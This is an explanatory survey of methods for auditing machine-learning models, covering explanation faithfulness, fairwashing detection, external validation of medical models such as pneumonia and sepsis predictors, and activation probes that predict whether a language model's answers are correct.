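Benchmarks from 2026 suggest that explanations are often partly faithful. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested SHAP scores for 116 internal features of a language model by changing each feature and measuring the effect. In the main comparison, SHAP's importance ranking had a correlation of 0.26 with the measured effects, which is better than chance but accounts for only about 7% of the variation in rank. The correlation for whether a feature pushed the output up or down was −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. The weights of a simple linear classifier did much better on direction, at 0.41. An auditor could use these SHAP scores to decide which features to test first, but not to predict what changing them would do.

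*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) studied training methods that push a model to give explanations people would approve of, testing them with planted shortcuts and six explanation methods. Some of this training made the explanations more plausible, but the gains in faithfulness were smaller and less consistent. A developer could easily take the more plausible explanations as a sign that the model itself had improved.

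The study also found the opposite problem. When the background matched the right answer in 95% of cases, one training method made the model rely more on the object and become more accurate on pictures with random backgrounds, but its explanations became less faithful for all six explanation methods. Anyone judging the model by its explanations would have missed the improvement that changing the background revealed.

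### Explanations from an owner with something to hide

*Fairwashing* means explaining a biased model in a way that makes it look fair. Several research groups have shown that explanations of a biased model can look innocuous even when they match most of its decisions.

Bordt and colleagues distinguish between cooperative settings, where everyone wants the same thing, and adversarial ones. A company and the doctors who use its skin-cancer detector both want it to work. But a bank that refuses someone a loan has a reason to give an explanation the applicant cannot contest. For each person in one credit dataset, the researchers found more than 100 different statements of the form "you would have got the loan if..." An applicant who receives one of them cannot know why the bank chose it.

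Even to check whether the explanation fits the model, an auditor needs to submit test cases and see the decisions. Bordt and colleagues argue that the bank's explanations are useless to an auditor with this access, who can investigate the decisions directly, for example by comparing approval rates for men and women on applications the bank did not choose. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) also treats this kind of access as the minimum for an informative audit.

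"Useless" is slightly too strong. If the bank claims that low income decided the case, the auditor can raise the income, leave everything else unchanged and see whether the decision changes. A claim that fails this test would count against the bank. But the evidence comes from the auditor's test, and passing it would not rule out bias elsewhere.

A dishonest owner might also give an auditor different answers from those it gives its customers. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proposes comparing the owner's answers with data from an independent source, such as decisions customers have received. On one income dataset, the comparison had a 57% to 80% chance of detecting manipulation for three of the four kinds tested. It works only if the independent source is reasonably accurate. Finding no inconsistency is therefore some reassurance that the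 owner is honest, but far from proof.

### Detecting fairwashing

The owner of a complicated model sometimes explains it with a simple model that imitates it, such as a short decision tree. *Washing The Unwashable* (Shahin Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) studies how to tell whether the simple model hides bias, measured as the difference between two groups' approval rates.

Even an imitation made in good faith can understate this difference. Suppose a bank's model approves 60% of one group and 40% of another, a gap of 20 percentage points. In both groups, a simple model that imitates it approves 90% of the people the bank's model approves and 10% of those it refuses. The simple model approves 58% of the first group (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) and 42% of the second, a gap of 16 points. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues prove that when the original model is biased, an imperfect imitation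 with the same error rates for both groups always shows a smaller gap. A smaller gap therefore doesn't by itself prove that whoever made the imitation was dishonest.

Their detector, FRAUD-Detect, instead checks whether the simple model copies the original equally well for both groups. In the example it does, with rates of 90% and 10% for each group. A large difference between the groups' rates is a sign of fairwashing. In tests on three datasets about rearrest, income and bank marketing, the measured difference grew as the fairwashing became more severe.

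How much bias an owner can hide depends on how large a difference the auditor tolerates. On the rearrest data, one model had a gap of 21.4 percentage points. With the detection threshold at 0.2, an owner who knew about the detector could present an imitation with no gap and escape detection. With a threshold of 0.1, the smallest gap the owner could present undetected was 10.7 points, so the owner could still hide half of the bias. A stricter threshold lets owners hide less but risks accusing honest ones. The method also covers only yes-or-no decisions, two groups and one definition of fairness.

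FRAUD-Detect doesn't need access to the original model, but it needs data on a set of people, including their group and the decisions they received. An auditor can already calculate the original model's gap for those people from this data, so the detector isn't necessary for finding the bias. It is most useful for showing that an explanation is misleading.

### What weights and training data add

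Test cases can reveal a failure but cannot show that there are no others, because there are too many possible inputs to try. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes what auditors gain from two further kinds of access.

*White-box access* means access to a model's weights and activations. An auditor who has it can use gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail, which for images is much more effective than guessing. The auditor can also patch components, train the model further to see whether unwanted abilities return, and produce explanations without relying on the owner. Casper and colleagues give the example of testing whether a language model adjusts its answers to a user's politics. If no classifier could predict from the activations whether the user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence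 that the model does not adjust its answers than a set of test conversations. This assumes the classifiers are good enough to find the information.

*Outside-the-box access* covers the training data, code, documentation and the owner's test results. An auditor could use the training data to count how often a hospital marker appears on diseased and healthy scans, and so suspect the shortcut before looking at any maps. The documentation might show that one hospital used a particular machine for its sickest patients. The auditor could also retrain the model without the markers and see whether its behaviour changes.

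Bordt and colleagues point out that there is no single correct explanation, even with full access. An auditor with full access can choose which questions to ask and run more powerful tests, but still has to confirm that customers are using the same model it tested.

Owners often object that auditors could leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors test models remotely without being able to copy the weights, or work at the company under confidentiality agreements. They compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear sites. They also say that audit reports should state what access the auditors had. Otherwise, a reader cannot tell whether "no problems found" followed a thorough search of the model or a few hundred questions.

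### Proving how the owner computed an explanation

Cryptography can provide some assurance when the owner keeps the model secret. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a bank first publishes a *commitment*, a code that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. For each decision, the bank sends the customer a *zero-knowledge proof*, which lets the customer verify a computation without seeing the private numbers in it.

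The proof covers an explanation by LIME, a method that Ribeiro and colleagues developed. LIME makes many slightly altered versions of the customer's data, records the model's answers, and fits a simple weighted sum to them. The features with the largest weights form the explanation. The bank and the customer each contribute a random number to the choice of altered versions, so the bank cannot pick convenient ones. The proof shows that the bank's fit is close to the best possible one, which is faster than repeating the fitting.

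Yadav and colleagues tested the system on three datasets about income and credit. For neural networks with the standard version of LIME, producing a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes, and checking it took about 0.12 seconds. A version that first searches for the nearest case with a different decision took nearly five minutes per proof. The networks had only two layers of 16 units, making them far smaller than most image or language models, so it is unclear how long producing and checking proofs would take for larger models.

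A valid proof guarantees that the bank used the committed model for both the decision and the explanation, and that it followed the stated procedure. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that the model could still produce biased decisions and innocuous explanations, and say that preventing this would require a further proof of how the bank trained it. The proof also does not make LIME more faithful. It can be valid even if the weighted sum poorly describes the model near the customer's data.

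What someone can conclude therefore depends on both the source of the explanation and the access they have:

| Who supplies the explanation | What the judge can access | What the judge can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The explanation alone | How the owner describes the decision, but not whether the description is true |
| Owner | The explanation and a valid proof | The committed model made the decision, and the owner followed the stated method; the model may still be biased |
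| Owner | Decisions on cases the judge chose | How the model treats those cases, and whether specific claims in the explanation hold for them |
| Auditor | The model's weights and activations | Which cues and components affect the output in the auditor's tests; others may remain undiscovered |
| Auditor | Weights, training data and documentation | Also where a shortcut probably came from, and whether it returns after retraining |

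## Comparing inspection with testing on outside data

A hospital that doubts an owner's explanation of a model can test the model on its own patients instead. *External validation* means testing a model on data from places, times or populations that did not supply its training data. It measures how large a failure is, requires no theory of how the model works, and produces results that are hard to dispute, such as the number of sick patients the model missed. Inspection can start before any outside data exist. It can also find the cause of a failure, and so predict at which new hospitals the model will fail.

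### Pneumonia models that recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a network on chest X-rays from two American hospitals. Pneumonia appeared in 1.2% of the X-rays from the National Institutes of Health and 34.2% of those from Mount Sinai. The network's AUROC was 0.931 on held-back X-rays from the same two hospitals but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

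The score of 0.931 was misleading even for the original hospitals. The network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. AUROC compares pairs of X-rays, and many pairs in the mixed test set came from different hospitals. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one gives an AUROC of 0.861 on that set. Splitting the results by source would have revealed the problem without any data from Indiana, as it did for the COVID-19 classifier built on PubMedCLIP.

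The researchers trained a second network to identify the hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of X-rays from both hospitals. The metal tokens that technicians place in the corner were a strong cue, but there were many others. On average, 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so cropping out the token would not have solved the problem.

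This still didn't prove that the pneumonia network used the hospital as a cue. The researchers therefore built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and varied only how the cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC, same two hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
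| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital predicted the diagnosis more strongly, the network did better at the hospitals it was trained on but worse in Indiana. The Indiana data included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so each figure in the last column is uncertain, but the pattern is consistent.

A model whose score drops sharply at a new site may still be the best choice there. The network trained on the original data from both Mount Sinai and the NIH lost more than 0.1 in Indiana, but it still scored 0.815 there, compared with 0.756 for the network trained on Mount Sinai alone and 0.725 for the one trained on the NIH alone. A hospital in Indiana should judge a model by its score there, regardless of its score elsewhere.

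Building a model for a single hospital does not remove the risk either. At Mount Sinai, a network could always tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department, where pneumonia was less common. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images.

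### Using both methods on COVID-19 X-rays

Early in the pandemic, many developers combined COVID-19 X-rays from one source with negative X-rays from another, so any difference between the sources could serve as a shortcut. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained some networks on a dataset of this kind and others on a dataset whose positive and negative X-rays came from the same region of Spain. When they tested each network on the other dataset, AUROC fell from 0.995 to 0.70 in one direction and from 0.992 to 0.76 in the other, a loss of about half of the networks' advantage over guessing.

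The drop could have had another cause, because many of the positive X-rays in the first dataset came from scientific publications, which may favour obvious cases, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests. But the gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, and it also appeared in simpler models.

Inspection pointed to specific shortcuts. Relevance maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the image edges and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. The researchers then trained another network to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. This network changed the lungs in ways a radiologist would expect, but it also changed the side markers and the image edges.

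The researchers tested the markers by swapping them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The log-odds of COVID-19 for the negative X-ray rose from −13.86 to −0.01, or from a probability of about one in a million to about 50%. For the positive X-ray, they fell from 10.00 to 4.37, which is still a probability of almost 99%. At most four of 1,000 random patches of the same size had a larger effect. The markers clearly affected the model's output, but the positive result also depended on something else.

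The external test and the swap together make a stronger case than either would alone, because the external test could not have identified the marker, and a hospital could not have used the swap to estimate how many patients the model would misdiagnose.

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) went further in *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI and the expertise of physicians*, inspecting five classifiers of skin images. A generative model altered each photograph so that a classifier would rate it as more or less likely to show cancer, and dermatologists described what had changed. The classifiers used the lesion's pigmentation, as dermatologists do, but also the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph.

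A clinic could act on this before collecting any confirmed diagnoses, by checking whether its cameras and lighting give a different colour balance from the training photographs. But a generated picture can change several things at once, so someone would still have to test the effect of colour balance by itself.

### A sepsis model that failed without anyone looking inside

By 2021, hundreds of US hospitals were using a model from the software company Epic Systems to warn of sepsis. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model's AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

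The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%), even though it raised alerts for 6,971 patients. About one in eight of the patients it flagged (843) had sepsis. Of those 843, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics, so doctors had usually acted without the model's help. A hospital can weigh these figures against the work of answering the alerts.

The study's senior researcher, Karandeep Singh, traced the gap to Epic's labels. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic used billing codes to identify patients with sepsis and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognise and when.

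A later Michigan study supports this explanation. Becker's Hospital Review reported that the model's accuracy was 62% on data from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, but 53% on data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The researchers thought some of the data probably reflected clinicians' own suspicions. Epic replied that other organisations, with different workflows, had published evidence that the model helped patients.

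Inspection might have raised this suspicion years earlier. Epic's first model was a logistic regression that included antibiotics among its predictors. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) say this may have contributed to its poor performance. Anyone who could see the inputs could have asked whether antibiotics were predicting sepsis or merely showing that a doctor already suspected it. As with the asthma rule, the predictor reflected the care patients had received. But reading the inputs would not have revealed that the model missed two thirds of cases.

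A single external test doesn't establish how well a model will perform elsewhere, either. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests in which the same Epic model had AUROCs from 0.47, worse than chance, to 0.83.

### Models with equal scores that behave differently

Two models trained in the same way can get the same test score and still behave differently in use. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this *underspecification* in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained networks repeatedly, changing only the random choices made during training. The resulting networks had nearly equal scores on ordinary test data, but their scores differed more on blurred or otherwise altered photographs. Medical networks also varied in how well they handled retinal images from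 a type of camera missing from the training data, and in how well they recognised skin conditions on different skin types.

Two networks trained on the pictures of stars and moons, for example, could rely on different cues because of these random choices. A successful external test is therefore evidence about the tested copy. If the developer retrains the model, the new copy may fail where the old one succeeded. This is a practical problem for Epic's second sepsis model. Hospitals adjust it to their own past data before using it, so two hospitals with the same product have different models.

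Comparing several copies can also reveal errors before a hospital has any confirmed diagnoses. If the copies disagree on many of the hospital's scans, some of them must be wrong. Agreement is less informative, since all the copies may have learned the same shortcut.

### When outside data share the shortcut

External validation exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working at the new site. Zech and colleagues mention chest tubes, which doctors use to treat a collapsed lung. A network could learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung, and it would do well in any hospital that treats patients this way. In an emergency department, it might miss the patients who most need a diagnosis, those who haven't been treated yet and so have no tube. A relevance map that highlights the tube would reveal the problem, as would a test on untreated patients.

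The COVID-19 study found signs of the same problem. Networks could recognise the direction of the X-ray beam and the patient's sex at new hospitals as well as familiar ones, and the difference in patient positioning appeared in both datasets. Shortcuts may therefore have raised even the outside scores of 0.70 and 0.76. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that developers should inspect medical models before deployment. Zech and colleagues put more weight on testing at many varied hospitals, because they considered the available methods for inspecting large networks inexact.

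Shared shortcuts can also come from how a whole field builds its datasets. Cancer researchers use software to separate *driver* mutations, which help a tumour grow, from harmless *passengers*. In *Current cancer driver variant predictors learn to recognize driver genes*, Raimondi, Passemiers and colleagues (2021) noticed that the known drivers occur in a small number of genes, while the passengers in most datasets are spread over thousands. A program could therefore do well by recognising the gene and ignoring the mutation.

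The researchers built a dummy predictor that labelled a mutation a driver whenever its gene contained at least one known driver in the dataset. Its AUROC was 0.981, higher than the best real program's 0.943. They then kept only genes that contained both driver and non-driver mutations, which left 4,093 mutations in 153 genes. The dummy's AUROC fell to 0.50, and those of the programs for finding drivers fell by between 0.08 and 0.28.

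The dummy had an unfair advantage, since it used the answers in the test data to identify the genes. Telling two mutations in one gene apart may also be harder. Still, most of the programs' apparent skill at judging mutations was hard to distinguish from skill at recognising genes. Testing on more data assembled the same way would not have exposed this. The researchers found it by examining how the data had been assembled, without examining how any of the programs worked.

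### When a visible shortcut makes little difference

Inspection can also make people worry too much, because a cue that stands out in an explanation may have little effect on accuracy. One example is the garbage truck watermark that relevance maps revealed.

In *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026) audited a language model that read clinical notes and predicted whether patients would go home the day after spine surgery. They had records of 1,956 operations, of which 438 were followed by a next-day discharge. SHAP scores showed that the model relied on words such as "discharge" and "dc", even though the researchers had filtered the notes by date. These words often meant that staff had already planned the discharge.

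They masked the influential discharge words in the training notes and retrained the model, but left the test notes unchanged.

| Measure | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Share of next-day discharges found | 68% | 57% |
| Share of discharge predictions that were right | 61% | 66% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.093 | 0.071 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. The retrained model found fewer discharges, but its probabilities were closer to the outcomes. AUROC fell by only 0.03. Either the words had mattered less than the SHAP scores suggested, or the model had learned to infer the same plans from other words.

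The study had no control that masked random words, so masking in general may have improved the probabilities. All the data came from one medical centre. Whether the words are a shortcut also depends on how the model is used. A manager counting free beds might want a model that uses doctors' plans, but a doctor deciding whether a patient is ready to leave gains nothing from a model that repeats the doctor's own plan.

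### Accuracy across hospitals and groups of patients

Wong, Currey and colleagues tested Epic's second sepsis model on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, while the first model's ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The second model was better at every site, but the sites needed very different alert thresholds. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. Michigan would have missed more cases if it had used Emory's threshold.

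A test's result also depends on how the cases are labeled. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the same product on 198,494 visits to hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system. Its AUROC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used.

The score also depends on the mix of patients. With the definition that gave 0.89 overall, the model scored 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. About 10% of them had sepsis, compared with 0.3% of the much larger group whom the department sent home. Much of the overall score came from telling these two groups apart, just as the pneumonia network gained from telling hospitals apart. For a doctor treating an admitted patient, 0.75 is the more relevant figure.

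By the same definition, the model scored 0.92 for Black patients and 0.88 for white patients, and between 0.88 and 0.90 across types of hospital. These results suggest that it ranks patients well within each group, but they don't show whether a single alert threshold would miss more cases in one group than another. The definition also counts a patient as having sepsis only if doctors suspected an infection and ordered tests or treatment for it. If doctors overlook sepsis more often in one group, the test will count those patients as healthy, and when the model misses them too, it will count that as correct.

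### Shuffling the labels

When no outside data exist, researchers can still test whether a model's score reflects what it was meant to learn. *Beyond Perfect Scores* (Wadduwage, Jayakody and Zimianitis, 2026) addresses datasets with many measurements from few sources, such as thousands of images of bacteria from ten strains. A network can learn to recognise each strain and remember whether it was labelled resistant to antibiotics. If images of the same strains appear in the test data, the network will do well without having learned anything about resistance itself.

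Their test shuffles the labels between whole strains, so that all images of one strain still share a label. They train a new network on each shuffled version and calculate

p = (number of shuffles with accuracy at least as high as the original) / (number of shuffles)

The p-value is the share of networks given shuffled labels that do at least as well as the original network. If p is high, the original accuracy is poor evidence of a real difference between the classes. On ten strains of bacteria, a network identified resistance with 72% accuracy, but nearly a third of the networks given shuffled labels did at least as well (p = 0.31).

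A test on data from only a few sources cannot provide strong evidence either way. Another experiment used two resistant strains of *Staphylococcus* and three susceptible ones. There are only ten ways to assign those labels to the five strains, so p could not fall below 0.1 however good the network was.

A low p doesn't rule out a shortcut. To check their method, Wadduwage and colleagues tinted pictures of some types of clothing red, using the tint as the signal to detect, and p fell to its minimum as the tint grew stronger. But if a hospital's scanner gave every diseased sample a similar tint, the test would give the same favourable result. The test can expose memorised sources, but exposing the scanner's tint would require inspection or data from another scanner.

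### What regulators ask for

As Müller and Berens (2026) note in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, the EU AI Act, World Health Organization guidelines and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) all stress robustness, fairness and transparency. The detailed requirements mostly concern testing. In principles published in 2021, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators asked developers to use data that represent the intended patients, and to keep test data independent of training data, including in the sites and equipment they come from. They also called for monitoring after deployment. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended reporting performance for subgroups of patients.

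The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have data suited to the setting where people will use them, and to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output and use it appropriately. It does not require a complete account of the mechanism. A developer could meet much of this standard with good test results and still not know which cues the model uses. The chest tube example shows why not knowing can be a problem, even when the tests cover many hospitals.

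### Inspect, predict, then test

Inspection and testing on outside data work best in sequence. Inspection suggests a cause for the model's behavior, and the tester uses it to predict how the model will handle particular cases, then collects those cases. For example, if relevance maps suggest that a pneumonia model relies on signs of a portable scanner, the tester would predict false alarms for healthy patients with portable X-rays and missed pneumonia in patients with ordinary ones.

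An ordinary sample may contain few such patients. If they make up 2% of 1,000 X-rays, there are 20 of them. A model that is right on half of these instead of 90% makes eight extra errors, which lowers its overall accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, a drop that would be easy to miss. In a test set of 200 such patients, the same model would make about 100 errors instead of 20.

Müller and Berens describe a stricter version of this test, in which a cue that appears with the diagnosis in the training data appears in cases without it in the test data. A model that relies on the cue will then do worse than one that ignores it. They also found that examining models' internal representations revealed differences that classification scores did not show, so inspection is still useful after a good result on one such test.

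If the model passes, the cue may matter less than the maps suggested, and the hospital can look for other cues. If the model fails, the developer can try to remove the cue and test again at a new site. In *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, Janizek, Erion and colleagues (2020) trained a pneumonia model to ignore whether the X-ray beam passed through the patient from the front or the back. It did better at outside hospitals than a standard model.

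The hospital also needs to test the model on an ordinary sample of its own patients, because a test set full of difficult cases exaggerates how often the model will fail in daily use. The ordinary sample provides an estimate of the error rate in daily use and may expose failures that the inspection did not predict.

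## Predicting from activations whether a language model's answer is right

An overall error rate doesn't show which answers are wrong, so researchers also try to use a language model's activations to predict whether each answer is correct. They do this with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict a property from activations.

A language model reads and writes text in pieces called *tokens*, each a word or part of a word. At every token, each layer of the model produces a list of activations, usually thousands of numbers long. A probe typically takes just one of these lists as input.

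### Building a probe

The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect questions with known answers.
2. Have the model answer them, and label each answer right or wrong.
3. Record the activations at a chosen layer and token.
4. Fit a classifier that predicts the label from the activations.
5. Test it on questions that played no part in the other steps.

The classifier is often a logistic regression:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

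Here p is the predicted probability that the answer is right, h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The term w·h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. Suppose there were only two activations, 1.5 and −0.5, with weights 0.8 and −1.2 and a constant of −0.4. Then w·h + b is 1.2 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 1.4, which gives a probability of 80%. With activations of −0.5 and 0.5, w·h + b is −1.4 and the probability is 20%.

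Fitting the probe means finding the weights that minimise

−(1/N) Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + ‖w‖² / 2C

where yᵢ is 1 if answer i was right and 0 if it was wrong. The first part is large when the probe gives a low probability to what actually happened. The second part penalises large weights, and a smaller C makes the penalty stronger. The penalty matters because a probe with thousands of weights can match a small training set by accident. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used this method with only 100 maths problems, labelling wrong answers 1 so that their probe predicted errors.

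Nobody knows in advance which layer is best, so researchers usually try several and keep the one that does best on validation questions. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) also chose the token this way. They then applied *Platt scaling*, which adjusts the probabilities so that, ideally, about 80% of the answers given an 80% probability of being right are right. AUROC doesn't measure this, because it depends only on how the probe ranks the answers.

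### Before, at and after the start of an answer

A probe can read the activations at the last token of the question, before the model has written anything. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, gave language models an extra output at this point and trained it to predict the probability that the model would answer correctly. After training on trivia, the extra output helped to identify which maths, coding and story-completion questions a model could answer, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated on these tasks. The predicted probability rose appropriately when the question came with a relevant source.

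Other probes use the model's activations on the answer itself. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a small neural network to classify statements as true or false from a language model's activations. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they trained it on five topics and tested it on a sixth, so that it couldn't succeed by learning facts about the test topic. *LUMOS* (2026) adapts their method to multiple-choice questions by scoring the question with each option and picking the highest-scoring option.

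In a longer answer, it matters which token's activations are used for the prediction. If a model answers a question about the capital of South Carolina with a full sentence, the important token is "Columbia". *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) uses a separate language model and some simple rules to find these tokens. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) reports that these tokens gave the strongest signal of any tested.

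Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. A probe can read the activations at any step of this reasoning, so a system could stop a failing attempt early.

### From trivia to other questions

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested whether a probe that reads only the question works on new subjects. They used six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and a simpler classifier than logistic regression. They averaged the activations for questions the model got right, did the same for those it got wrong, and drew a line from the second average to the first. A new question's score is how far along that line its activations lie, which ranks questions by how likely the model is to get them right but doesn't give a probability.

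They trained the probes on general trivia and then tested them on other sets without retraining:

| Test questions | AUROC, lowest to highest of six models |
|---|---|
| Trivia (new questions) | 0.73–0.83 |
| The country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 |
| A notable person's year of birth | 0.68–0.83 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 |
| Maths word problems | 0.50–0.60 |

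The probes did well on most of the factual sets and on simple arithmetic, but were close to chance on word problems. Activations can still contain information about word problems, since Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes directly on the same benchmark, GSM8K, and reached about 0.77 with two maths models. The signal that predicts success on trivia apparently differs from the one that predicts success on word problems.

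About 160 trivia questions were enough to train a useful probe, and 2,560 worked as well as the full set of more than 48,000. A company could therefore label a few hundred of its own users' questions and train a probe on those, which would be safer than assuming that one trained on trivia will work for them. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) argues that such signals depend on superficial resemblance to familiar text, which is another reason for caution.

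### Choosing which model should answer

Lugoloobi and colleagues trained question-only probes to predict a model's success at maths and coding. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small maths model, the probes had an average AUROC of 0.84 across three maths benchmarks, and the same score on the largest of them, MATH, which has 5,000 test problems. A classifier given only the words of the question reached 0.76 on MATH, so some of the signal was in the wording.

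They also studied GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with low, medium and high settings for how long it reasons. Its answers improved with longer reasoning, but the probe's average AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. The separate results give a more mixed picture:

| Benchmark | Test questions | AUROC, low reasoning | AUROC, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
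| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Average of these three | | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| AMC (not in the average) | 2,975 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

Most of the drop in the average comes from AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems. With high reasoning, the model got 28 of them right, so the figure of 0.38 depends only on where the probe ranked the two wrong answers. The declines on GSM8K and AMC are better evidence that long reasoning can make success harder to predict, though there was no decline on MATH. One possible reason for the declines is that the probe reads the activations before the model has done most of its reasoning.

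The researchers then used the probes for *routing*, which means choosing a model for each question. They trained one probe for each of five options (two other models, and GPT-OSS-20B at its three settings) and picked the option with the highest value of

p − λc

where p is the predicted chance of success, c is the option's typical cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ is how much the user cares about cost. Suppose λ is 0.2, a cheap model costs 0.1 and an expensive one costs 1. On an easy question, their chances of success might be 90% and 95%. The cheap model scores 0.90 − 0.02 = 0.88 and the expensive one 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75, so the cheap model answers. If a harder question lowers their chances to 30% and 90%, the scores are 0.28 and 0.70, and the expensive model answers.

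On MATH, routing matched the most expensive option for about 70% less money:

| Method | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning | 92.0% | $40 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | 91.4% | $12 |
| Routing, λ = 0.1 | 92.1% | $13 |
| Routing, λ = 0.2 | 91.7% | $10 |
| Routing with perfect predictions | 95.7% | $6 |

However, using medium reasoning for every question would have saved almost as much and lost only 0.6 percentage points of accuracy. Compared with that policy, the probes saved about $1 to $2 or added less than a point of accuracy. On GSM8K they had no advantage, because always using one inexpensive maths model was just as accurate and slightly cheaper. The last row of the table shows how much better routing could be if the predictions improved.

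### Reading the reasoning as the model writes it

Yuan and colleagues trained probes on the activations of models solving maths problems step by step. For Qwen2.5-3B, a probe that read the end of the reasoning had an AUROC of 0.95 on 200 new problems. When the researchers asked the model to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, its ratings averaged 4.55 for wrong answers and 4.87 for right ones, so they would hardly have helped a user tell them apart.

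A probe using only the first step's activations reached 0.787 on 89 problems (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 0.84). A classifier using only the text of that step reached 0.59, so the activations seem to contain information that the text doesn't.

David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, found an even earlier signal. After four tokens of reasoning, a probe had an AUROC of 0.84 on a mixture of easy and hard maths problems. Part of that score came from telling easy problems from hard ones, since the AUROC was lower within each group, at 0.77 for the easy problems and 0.72 for the hard ones.

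Both studies limited the reasoning to 512 tokens, which gave the probes another possible shortcut. In David's study, 566 of 1,500 attempts reached the limit, and most of those were wrong. A probe could do well by predicting which problems need a long solution, even if it couldn't detect any mistakes. The limit might also explain why the largest model in Yuan and colleagues' study, with 72 billion parameters, solved only 33% of its training problems while a model a tenth of its size solved 62%. Repeating the experiments with a much higher limit would show how much of the signal remains.

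To check whether their probe was only detecting hard problems, Yuan and colleagues had models attempt the same problem five times and compared the right and wrong attempts. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe predicted an average error chance of 48% for wrong attempts and 28% for right ones. For a model with 14 billion parameters, the figures were 50% and 45%, so the probe barely distinguished that model's wrong attempts from its right ones.

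### Detecting an error without being able to fix it

If activations reveal an error, changing them might correct it. Yuan and colleagues tried four ways of using the probe or the activations to improve answers:

- They subtracted the probe's error direction from the activations as the model wrote. Accuracy rose by at most 4 percentage points, and the strongest version lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 6.
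- They generated 12 attempts and kept the one with the lowest predicted chance of error. For Qwen2.5-3B this gave 62% accuracy, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for the most common answer.
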